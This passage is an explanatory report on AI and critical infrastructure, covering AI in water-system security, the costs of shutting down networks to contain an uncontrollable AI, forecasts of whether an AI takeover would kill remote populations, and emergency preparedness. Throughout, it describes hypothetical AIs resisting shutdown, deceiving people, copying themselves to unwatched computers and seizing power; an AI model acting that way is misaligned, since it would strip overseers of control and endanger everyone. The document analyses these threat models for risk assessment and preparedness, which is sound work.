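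Some tools are designed for industrial systems. In June 2026, Dragos released an assistant that lets analysts ask in plain language which equipment is vulnerable and which threats matter most. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) notes that analysts still make the final decision. NPR reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University, also funded by DARPA, are training AI agents to defend water systems in real time. These agents could help small utilities, which often have one or two operators and no security specialist.

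Finding a flaw is much quicker than fixing it in a working plant, because the manufacturer has to approve the repair and the operator may have to stop the plant to install it. Suppose attackers need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a waterworks needs 90 days to repair it, so the plant is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days and the repair still takes 90, the plant is exposed for 85 days. The waterworks would have to finish the repair in 35 days to keep its exposure at 30.

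Emerson Brooking, a security specialist quoted in Skinner's November article, warns that each repair also risks knocking dependent systems offline, as some upgrades did that month. The FBI now recommends that organisations isolate affected computers automatically, because people may react too slowly to an AI attack. This is sensible for an office network, but in a waterworks, isolating the wrong computer could stop a pump.

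For now, defenders could prevent many attacks without AI. Changing default passwords and taking controllers off the public internet would have stopped most of the July attacks on water systems. AI therefore probably favours attackers against small, neglected utilities and helps defenders most in large companies that can make repairs quickly. Nobody has measured whether it helps attackers or defenders more overall.

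### Switching off networks on purpose

If an uncontrollable AI spread across the internet, governments might consider switching off the networks it used. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer examined several responses to such an AI, including a worldwide internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions. He doubted that any of them would work reliably. A pulse could also destroy the grid that people need for water and food, even if the AI had not damaged it.

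An internet shutdown would do less damage because the power would stay on, but it would still stop most card payments, orders for food and medicines, and many phone calls. In 2016, the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies and civil society organisations, published an estimate that a shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For 340 million Americans, that comes to about $800 million a day. This figure leaves out deaths, and it is probably far too low now because shops, hospitals and banks have since moved so much of their work to cloud services.

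Companies have already harmed their customers by shutting down as a precaution. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline itself for five days because it feared the attack would spread. Drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol. UNFI also emptied supermarket shelves when it shut down its network as a precaution in 2025.

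Officials would have to weigh a certain harm against an uncertain one. A shutdown saves more lives than it costs if:

p × e × H > C

Here p is the probability that the AI would otherwise cause a disaster, e is the probability that the shutdown prevents it, H is the number of deaths in the disaster and C is the number of deaths the shutdown causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a week without the internet would kill 1,000 people and the disaster would kill a million. If the shutdown works half the time, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.2 per cent. If it works only one time in a hundred, p must exceed 10 per cent.

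A threshold of 0.2 per cent would justify acting on very weak evidence, but it would also produce many false alarms. If officials shut down the internet every time they saw a risk of 0.3 per cent, they would be wrong more than 300 times for each real disaster. They would also have to decide when to reconnect. A copy of the AI could remain on a computer that was offline during the shutdown, so a week might turn into a month while investigators searched, and a month would be much harder for shops and hospitals to cope with.

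A narrower shutdown would be less harmful. If Thickstun is right that only a small number of data centres can run the most capable models, governments could switch those off and leave the rest of the internet working. Operators might be able to turn off the specialised AI chips and keep the ordinary servers in the same buildings running. The shutdown would have to happen in every country that hosted the AI, before it had moved to computers that nobody was watching.

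The harm would also grow as utilities and hospitals rely more on AI. A waterworks that uses AI only to write reports could lose it without interrupting the water supply. But if the AI controlled the pumps and the waterworks no longer employed anyone who could run them by hand, switching off the AI could stop the water.

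## Whether an AI takeover would spare remote populations

People who grow their own food and draw their own water would be among the most likely to survive if AI brought down the electrical grid. An AI takeover is a different danger, because the AI would still be there afterwards. In a takeover, AIs whose aims conflict with their developers' aims seize practically all power, and no group of people controls them.

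Nothing like an AI takeover has happened. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. However, some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own.

### The argument from remoteness

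In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, many forecasters thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction because killing almost everyone would be difficult. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, summarised their reasoning. The forecasters argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would use a lot of resources hunting them down and gain nothing, because they pose no threat. One team compared remote communities in Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which it said an AI would also have no reason to exterminate.

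The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. With 8.3 billion people alive, more than 99.99994 per cent would have to die. One team estimated that there are about 10,000 uncontacted people, so these people alone could keep humanity above the threshold.

The forecasters were right about the numbers, but the rest of the argument assumes that an AI would kill people deliberately, one group after another. If it made a region uninhabitable for some other reason, the people there would die without any extra effort on its part. Being harmless also doesn't protect people who live on land or resources that others want. The loggers and miners who threaten isolated peoples today mostly want their timber and land.

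### What the forecasters predicted

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on various risks. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast for dates after 2030.

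| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's main report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent.

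Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often forecasters expected an AI catastrophe to kill nearly everyone. For AI catastrophes by 2100, the result is about 18 per cent for superforecasters (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and 25 per cent for AI experts (3 ÷ 12). For nuclear war, the superforecasters' medians give about 2 per cent (0.074 ÷ 4). The superforecasters therefore expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors, but they seem to have thought distance would protect people much less from AI than from nuclear weapons.

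*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

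The superforecasters' record is not a good reason to prefer their lower estimates. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects.

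Superforecasters would consider extinction more likely if they expected faster AI progress, but they would still consider it less likely than experts do. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters then raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent.

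The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest forecasts, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The published results don't include a forecast for extinction, so they don't show whether experts still expect survivors.

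### Side effects that distance does not escape

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that an AI might not bother to hunt down remote people. But it argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would expand its industry exponentially once it controlled the world. It might cover the land with power plants and data centres, heat the planet with their waste heat, or take the planet apart for raw materials. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which has a limited radius, this growth would eventually reach everyone.

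Waste heat shows how quickly that could happen. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Suppose an AI's industry starts at that level and doubles its energy use every year. After n years, it gives off:

20 × 2^n terawatts

If energy use doubled every year, after nine years it would reach about 10,000 terawatts, or 20 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use doubled every 40 years, roughly as it has recently, it would take 360 years to reach the same level.

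The one-year doubling time is invented, and mines and factories might take much longer to build. The calculation also assumes a source such as nuclear fusion, which adds heat to the planet. Solar panels mostly capture energy that would have warmed the ground, but covering all the world's land with today's panels would supply only about half of the 10,000 terawatts. In either case, remote people would lose their climate or their land. Farmers, herders and hunters might suffer early, because they depend directly on local rain, soil and wildlife.

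Some forecasters replied that an AI could find far more resources in space than on Earth. That might eventually reduce its demand for the Earth's resources, but the AI would have to build its first rockets and factories here.

The weakest step in the reply is the assumption that the AI would be completely indifferent to people. AISafety.info acknowledges that humans might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly, or if someone stopped the takeover partway.

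### How little it might cost to spare people

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them all by expanding its industry. But he thinks a very weak reason might be enough to save them, because keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach in space.

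An AI might have such a reason because its training left it with some concern for people. It might also expect other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and gives these guesses:

| Cause of death after a takeover | Risk of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
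| The AI actively wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people die on average, unless expansion causes extinction | 5% |

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average, which adds another 26 percentage points to the expected death toll and brings it to about half of everyone alive.

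The figure for industrial expansion depends mainly on two guesses. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 85 per cent chance that this motive is enough:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

That leaves a 28 per cent chance of mass death, which Greenblatt lowers slightly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. A weak motive to spare people could fail if the AI were impatient, or if several AIs were racing and any that slowed down for people's sake fell behind. The AI might also never get round to acting on the motive, much as human organisations neglect easy tasks that matter little to them.

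A reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that developers who could make an AI care would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Replacing the first 85 per cent with 12 per cent gives a result of about 0.10, which means that industrial expansion would kill most people in about nine cases out of ten. Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from the estimate of whether an AI would care, which nobody knows how to measure.

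The way people treat isolated peoples is evidence both for and against an AI sparing remote populations. India keeps boats away from the island of the Sentinelese and gives up very little by doing so. In the Amazon, where the land is worth more, governments often fail to keep loggers and miners out of isolated peoples' territory. An AI expanding everywhere would have a use for almost any land.

Even if people survived an AI takeover, they might not keep their way of life. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in a shelter, so an AI that cared only slightly about them might choose the shelter. Herders and hunters would then depend on machines as completely as city dwellers do now.

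### How hard it would be to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, examines whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed. The team started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and scattered for any AI to wipe out, and looked for a scenario that would disprove it. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

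| Method | RAND's finding | Would distance protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors | Yes, many of them |
| Engineered diseases | A combination might kill nearly everyone it reached, so the team could not rule out extinction | Yes, if they avoided all contact and the AI did not come after them |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet too hot | No |

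Some communities would isolate themselves during a deadly pandemic, so the AI would then have to find them. Combining methods would make extinction more likely. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a warning from the RAND report that a much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

According to the RAND team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and could keep running without human help. They concluded that none of their extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

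In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects that an AI could first take control with few deaths, then kill people by any method and over any length of time. As an example of control gained with few deaths, the group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender.

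The objection is fair, but it changes the question, because the RAND team studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it could take over. The objection matters most for their conclusion about accidents. They thought an AI would have to hide its production of greenhouse gases, which it could only do deliberately. An AI that already ruled the world would have no one to hide from, and could overheat the planet as a by-product of something else. RAND's analysis is therefore good evidence that an AI would struggle to kill everyone while people could still fight back, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a takeover.

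### Power, chips and repair crews

An AI that destroyed industrial society too early would also destroy its own supplies. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power stations, make the spare parts and build the chips that AI needs. Much chipmaking knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

| What the AI needs | How long it might last without people | What would have to replace them |
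|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hours to weeks from the grid | Machines that run and repair power stations, or solar panels and batteries of its own |
| Cooling and spare parts | Weeks to months | Robots that can do varied repairs, and automated parts factories |
| Chips | 5 to 7 years each | Automated mines, chemical plants and chip factories |
| Robots | Perhaps a few years | Robots that build and repair other robots |

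The chip lifetime comes from AI Impacts, and the other times are rough judgements. Like the hospital that ran out of water before diesel, the AI would stop when its first essential supply ran out, which would probably be electricity.

An AI could get round some of these limits. Suppose chips fail at random after six years on average, so that the share still working after t years is e^(−t/6). An AI that needed only 1 per cent of the world's chips would have enough for almost 28 years. It could also keep some skilled people alive and force or persuade them to work. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the workers it would need are spread across many countries.

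An AI could do without people only if it had a robotic industry that could maintain and copy itself. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that building one might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. People would probably notice the construction and could attack it before it was finished. AI Impacts also expects an AI to test its skills before relying on them, and people could detect those tests.

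This protection will weaken if companies automate the same work for profit, because an AI that learned to run a power station or a chip factory would then look like a useful product. RAND has warned that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Forecasts of AGI are a poor guide to when AI could do this work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, most likely around 2050. The report's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so AI could meet it and still need people to repair power lines. The 2050 date may also be too late, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

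The need for human labour would restrain only an AI that planned far ahead and understood what it depended on. An AI pursuing a short-term goal might destroy the grid without caring that it would shut itself down too. AI Impacts acknowledges this and compares it to a murder-suicide, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. An AI could also overestimate what its robots could do, or carry out the orders of a person who wanted mass destruction. In these cases billions of people might die, but the AI would probably stop running soon afterwards.

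### When low-technology living would help

The survivors of such a reckless attack would face an ordinary collapse, in which people with land, tools and farming skills would have the best chance. The same would be true after a nuclear war started by an AI that did not survive it.

In a pandemic, isolation would matter more than low technology. Small-scale farmers who visit markets every week could catch the disease there, and they would have fewer medicines than people in cities. Communities that avoid all outsiders would be safer until someone carried the disease to them.

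If an AI took control while it still needed human workers, it would have a reason to keep the cities supplied. Remote people might notice little change, but the engineers and power-station staff the AI relied on might be just as safe, at least until robots replaced them.

After that, low-technology living by itself would give people almost no protection. If the AI cared slightly about people, it could keep a city dweller alive as easily as a herder. If it was indifferent and kept expanding, remote people might live a few years or decades longer than others, depending on where it built first and how fast it grew. If it wanted everyone dead, remote people could survive only where it failed to find them, and hiding wouldn't protect them from a change in the climate.

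## Preparing for a long loss, and what it costs

Preparation would help little against an AI that had already taken over, but it could shorten a blackout or keep people alive through one. Most measures work against only one kind of failure. A spare transformer, for example, won't help a supermarket whose ordering software has crashed.

The prices below are rough. Those for diesel and grain assume €1.80 a litre and $250 a tonne.

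| Main failure | Measure | Time it buys | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital outage | Manual controls | Days to weeks, while trained staff last | Mostly wages and drills |
| Digital outage | Cash and offline payment | About 3 days with the recommended Dutch cash reserve, up to 7 under Sweden's offline card plan | €70 set aside per adult in the Netherlands |
| Regional blackout | Fuel reserves | 60 hours, if the example hospital doubles its tank | About €16,000 of diesel, plus the tank |
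| Regional blackout | Local grids that can run alone | As long as there is fuel, sun or flowing water | Roughly $2 million to $4 million per megawatt |
| Regional blackout | Emergency wells | Weeks or longer, if someone maintains the pumps | Depends on depth and ground |
| Regional blackout | Household supplies | 3 to 7 days | Little, for families that already keep some tins and pasta |
| Destroyed equipment | Spare transformers | Up to two years or more for each one lost | Several million dollars each |
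| Worldwide loss | Food stocks | A month for a million people, from 18,000 tonnes of grain | About $4.5 million, plus storage and milling |
| Worldwide loss | Shortwave radio | None directly, but people could organise sooner | About $5 million for a basic world network |

A local grid, or microgrid, has its own generators or batteries and can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. Water pumps are an obvious first use. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a model in which small generators near pumping stations raised a water system's score on a resilience index by about 13 per cent. The score doesn't show how many more hours the taps would run.

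Careful siting can make backup much cheaper. The National Research Council suggests that utilities that need extra power plants for peak demand anyway could build small ones close to pumps and railways. It also points out that a city doesn't need a generator at every filling station and cash machine, as long as some have one and people know where those are. Traffic lights with low-power LED lamps and batteries kept working in parts of Ohio during the 2003 blackout.

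Protecting a whole grid costs far more. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, or about $60 per American, and that doing the same worldwide would cost about $100 billion. Defences against cyberattack would cost extra. The American figure comes from 2014 testimony by Peter Pry, who campaigned for this kind of protection.

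### Finland, Sweden and the EU

Finland relies heavily on national reserves. A small charge on energy funds its National Emergency Supply Agency, which aims, together with private companies, to hold about five months' normal use of imported fuels, as well as the grain reserve of roughly nine months. The government advises households to keep enough supplies for only three days.

Sweden expects more of its households. In November 2024 the government began sending every home a brochure advising people to prepare to manage for at least a week. At 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, a family of four would need to store 84 litres. Sweden gave up most of its Cold War food stocks around the end of the last century and is now rebuilding them, starting in the north.

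The European Union mainly gives advice. In March 2025 the European Commission recommended that people be able to look after themselves for 72 hours, a policy partly inspired by German and Nordic plans, according to The Irish Times' *Stockpile 72 hours of supplies in case of disaster or attack* (2025). On 3 November 2026 the Commission published more detailed guidelines, which cover emergency bags, lessons for young children and information for people with disabilities. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding.

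Finland is the best prepared of the three for a blackout lasting months, because it has reserves to draw on after household supplies run out. Using them would still require lorries, fuel and working mills. Sweden's longer household target would help more in the first week, but meeting it depends on people having the money and space to store supplies.

### What 72 hours covers

The Commission chose 72 hours as the time people might have to wait for help, according to Maarten Vergauwen, who worked on the EU strategy, in BTA's *Citizens Should Be Ready to Cope for 72 Hours in Crises* (2026). It is not a forecast of how long an outage would last.

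Three days of supplies would have been more than enough for the Iberian blackout of 2025. They would have run out 32 hours before the last customers in Berlin got their power back in January 2026, and about four days before the worst-affected homes in the Münsterland did in 2005.

Most services that people use directly, such as mobile phones and cash machines, would fail long before the 72 hours were up. According to the National Research Council, major radio stations have fuel for several days, so a battery radio is one of the most useful things a household can own.

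The fourth day could be harder than the first, because families would start to need help just as other supplies were running out. By then many warehouses would have stopped operating, some shops would be empty, and the waterworks in the German study would have about two days of fuel left.

Household supplies would still give the authorities time. Suppose a city of a million people loses its mains water and each emergency well can serve 6,000 people. The city needs about 167 working wells to supply everyone. If 80 per cent of people have enough water at home for three days, it needs only about 33 wells at first, and crews can use those days to get the rest working.

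### ALLFED's plans for a worldwide loss

In a GCIL, nobody would arrive with help after three days. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) therefore looks for ways to produce food, heat and some power with whatever is left.

Farmers would plant more legumes, which need no nitrogen fertiliser, and crops that yield many calories per hectare, such as potatoes and groundnuts. They could fertilise their fields with ash from wood dug out of landfills. Ash contains potassium and phosphorus but hardly any nitrogen, so the legumes would be essential. To clear new land without chainsaws, people would strip a ring of bark from each tree, wait for it to die and dry out, then burn it.

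People would also have to change their diet quickly. ALLFED's *Low tech solutions* estimates that many new food sources would take at least 6 to 12 months to expand. It proposes feeding people the maize, soybeans and oats that animals now eat. Horses and cattle would pull cars with dead engines, and crews would fit sails to cargo ships.

None of this would work if people didn't hear about it. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers, each receiver with backup power, a laptop and a printer. Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so they can cross oceans without cables or satellites. Eighty per cent of the world's people would be within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without an engine. But each receiver would serve about 1.7 million people, so local volunteers would have to copy and spread the instructions.

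Engineers have tried some of these ideas on a small scale.

| Proposal | What people have tried |
|---|---|
| Running engines on wood gas | Common in Europe during the Second World War; ALLFED got 20 kilowatts of electricity from a 2004 Ford Falcon |
| Chipping wood for fuel | An ALLFED prototype chipped 3.6 cubic metres in less than a day |
| Heating homes with converted ovens | ALLFED turned one electric oven into a wood stove giving 2.6 kilowatts |
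| Protein from leaves | ALLFED screened nine kinds of crop waste for toxins |
| Animal power | Long history, and a partial return in Cuba in the 1990s; no fast worldwide change |
| World shortwave network | Amateurs and armed forces use shortwave; ALLFED's network is a costed proposal |

The car test is the most promising. Wood gas forms when wood burns with too little air, and an ordinary petrol engine can run on it after some changes. Lifting an emergency ration of 15 litres of water a day for each of a million people by 50 metres takes about 85 kilowatts around the clock, before losses in pumps and pipes. Five cars running on wood gas could supply that, while doing it by hand would take roughly 3,400 people.

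According to ALLFED, existing wood chippers could supply enough fuel to meet up to 4 per cent of the world's electricity demand this way. That would take about 7 million converted cars, as well as people to fell the trees. The tests also don't show how well untrained people could copy the designs during a disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues want to test written instructions on such people, but funding is short. ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 after a major funder cut its support, according to its review of that year.

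### The 2021 cost-effectiveness model

Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether a dollar spent preparing for a loss of industry would do more good than another dollar spent on AI safety research. They measured the benefit as the expected share of humanity's long-term future that the dollar would save. That future includes people who might live thousands or millions of years from now, so permanent collapse would be far worse than the deaths alone suggest.

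Model 1 uses mostly David Denkenberger's estimates and a poll, and model 2 uses Anders Sandberg's estimates, made when he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The two versions' averages for a worldwide loss differ widely.

| Average input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparation | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years it stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Chance of a worldwide loss per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
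| Share of the long-term future lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that harm that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |

Multiplying the last four rows gives a rough idea of the total benefit:

- model 1: 25 × 0.003 × 0.16 × 0.40 ≈ 0.5 per cent of the future
- model 2: 20 × 0.0009 × 0.07 × 0.03 ≈ 0.004 per cent

The results differ by a factor of more than 100, mostly because the two men disagreed about how well preparation would work. The optimistic 40 per cent comes from the poll, which the researchers took in San Francisco in 2018 at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time. The audience had just heard a talk on the subject and chose from very broad ranges. Half of them chose "10 to 100 per cent" for the share of the future lost without more preparation, which the researchers recorded as 30 per cent. This is weak evidence, and there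 was hardly any evidence about how likely a worldwide loss is. The researchers found no estimate for a global cyberattack or for a pandemic that stops industry.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the researchers gave each one a range and ran a simulation that drew 32,000 sets of values from those ranges and calculated the benefit per dollar for each set. The simulation also included the chance of losing only a tenth of the world's industry. They did the same for AI safety, using a model adapted from the Oxford Prioritisation Project and assuming that AI safety had already received $3 billion. Their "confidence" is the share of draws in which preparation did more good than AI safety.

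They also assumed that the value of an extra dollar halves each time the total already spent doubles. Less than $100,000 had gone directly to this kind of preparation, so the next dollar would be worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth.

| Spending on preparation | Model 1: average benefit relative to AI safety | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: average benefit relative to AI safety | Model 2: confidence |
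|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times | over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last of about 40 million dollars | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

The researchers conclude with 76 to 95 per cent confidence that spending about $40 million on preparation is better value than spending on AI safety. For the last dollar of that sum, their confidence is 50 to 88 per cent.

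Confidence that preparation does more good than AI safety can also be misleading, because it ignores the size of the difference. Suppose preparation always does 1 unit of good, while AI safety does 40 units half the time and nothing otherwise. Preparation does more good half the time, but AI safety does 20 units on average. This example gives the 50 per cent and the 0.05 (1/20) in the bottom row. Judged by averages, preparation is the better use of money only up to roughly $2 million with Sandberg's inputs and $500 million with Denkenberger's. The case for spending the first million or two is therefore much stronger than the case for spending the full $40 million.

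The result for the next dollar reversed only when the researchers set four inputs in model 2, or seven in model 1, to pessimistic values at once. This test doesn't rule out a mistake in the models' structure. A reader of the posted draft, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, objected to its claim of 99 to 100 per cent confidence, and the researchers agreed to describe the figure as the model's result. They also wrote in the post that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

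The researchers were not neutral, since Denkenberger and Ross Tieman worked for ALLFED and Joshua Pearce had written a book with Denkenberger about feeding people after catastrophes. But two of the four had also published on AI safety.

The comparison with AI is now out of date. In 2021 the researchers could still write that existing AI generally did one specific task, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner, which makes AI safety more urgent. AGI's earlier arrival could also shorten the time for which preparation is useful. If AI transformed the world within 5 years, plans otherwise useful for 25 years would be useful for only a fifth as long. But AI may also make a devastating cyberattack more likely, which would raise the value of preparing for one.

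### Does preparing for collapse make it more likely?

Money spent on ox yokes and wood stoves can't also go towards protecting the grid, but $40 million is only 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of protecting the American grid. Money is probably less scarce than the time of the few specialists who work on these risks.

A backup plan might also lead governments to put less effort into preventing a blackout, if they believed that everyone could survive without electricity. Denkenberger and colleagues allowed for this in model 1 with a range from a 3 per cent loss of benefit to a 3 per cent gain. They included a gain because a good plan might also deter terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation. Sandberg set the effect to zero, and neither he nor Denkenberger's group had any data on it.

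Some measures help both to prevent a long loss of infrastructure and to survive one. Staff who can run a waterworks by hand can stop a cyberattack from cutting off the water, and spare transformers can end a blackout before food runs out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI, arguing that spare infrastructure and fallback procedures can keep a severe disruption from growing into a global catastrophe.

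Preparation could also make it easier to contain a dangerous AI. Officials might hesitate to switch off networks or power if they expected people to starve. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore recommends making power and food supplies more resilient to such a shutdown, and suggests that food is probably the easiest place to start because the research already exists. No state has acted on that research, according to the paper. In the earlier example of a week-long internet shutdown, officials would be justified in acting if the risk of disaster exceeded 0.2 per cent. If preparation halved the deaths from the shutdown, the threshold would drop to 0.1 per cent. Officials would then have less reason to hesitate in a real emergency, but they might also shut down the internet unnecessarily more often.

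Converted ovens and ox-drawn cars would help only after a collapse, so whether they are worth the money depends on how many lives they might save then. People could also lose control to AI gradually, while the power stays on and the shops stay full, and none of these measures would help with that.
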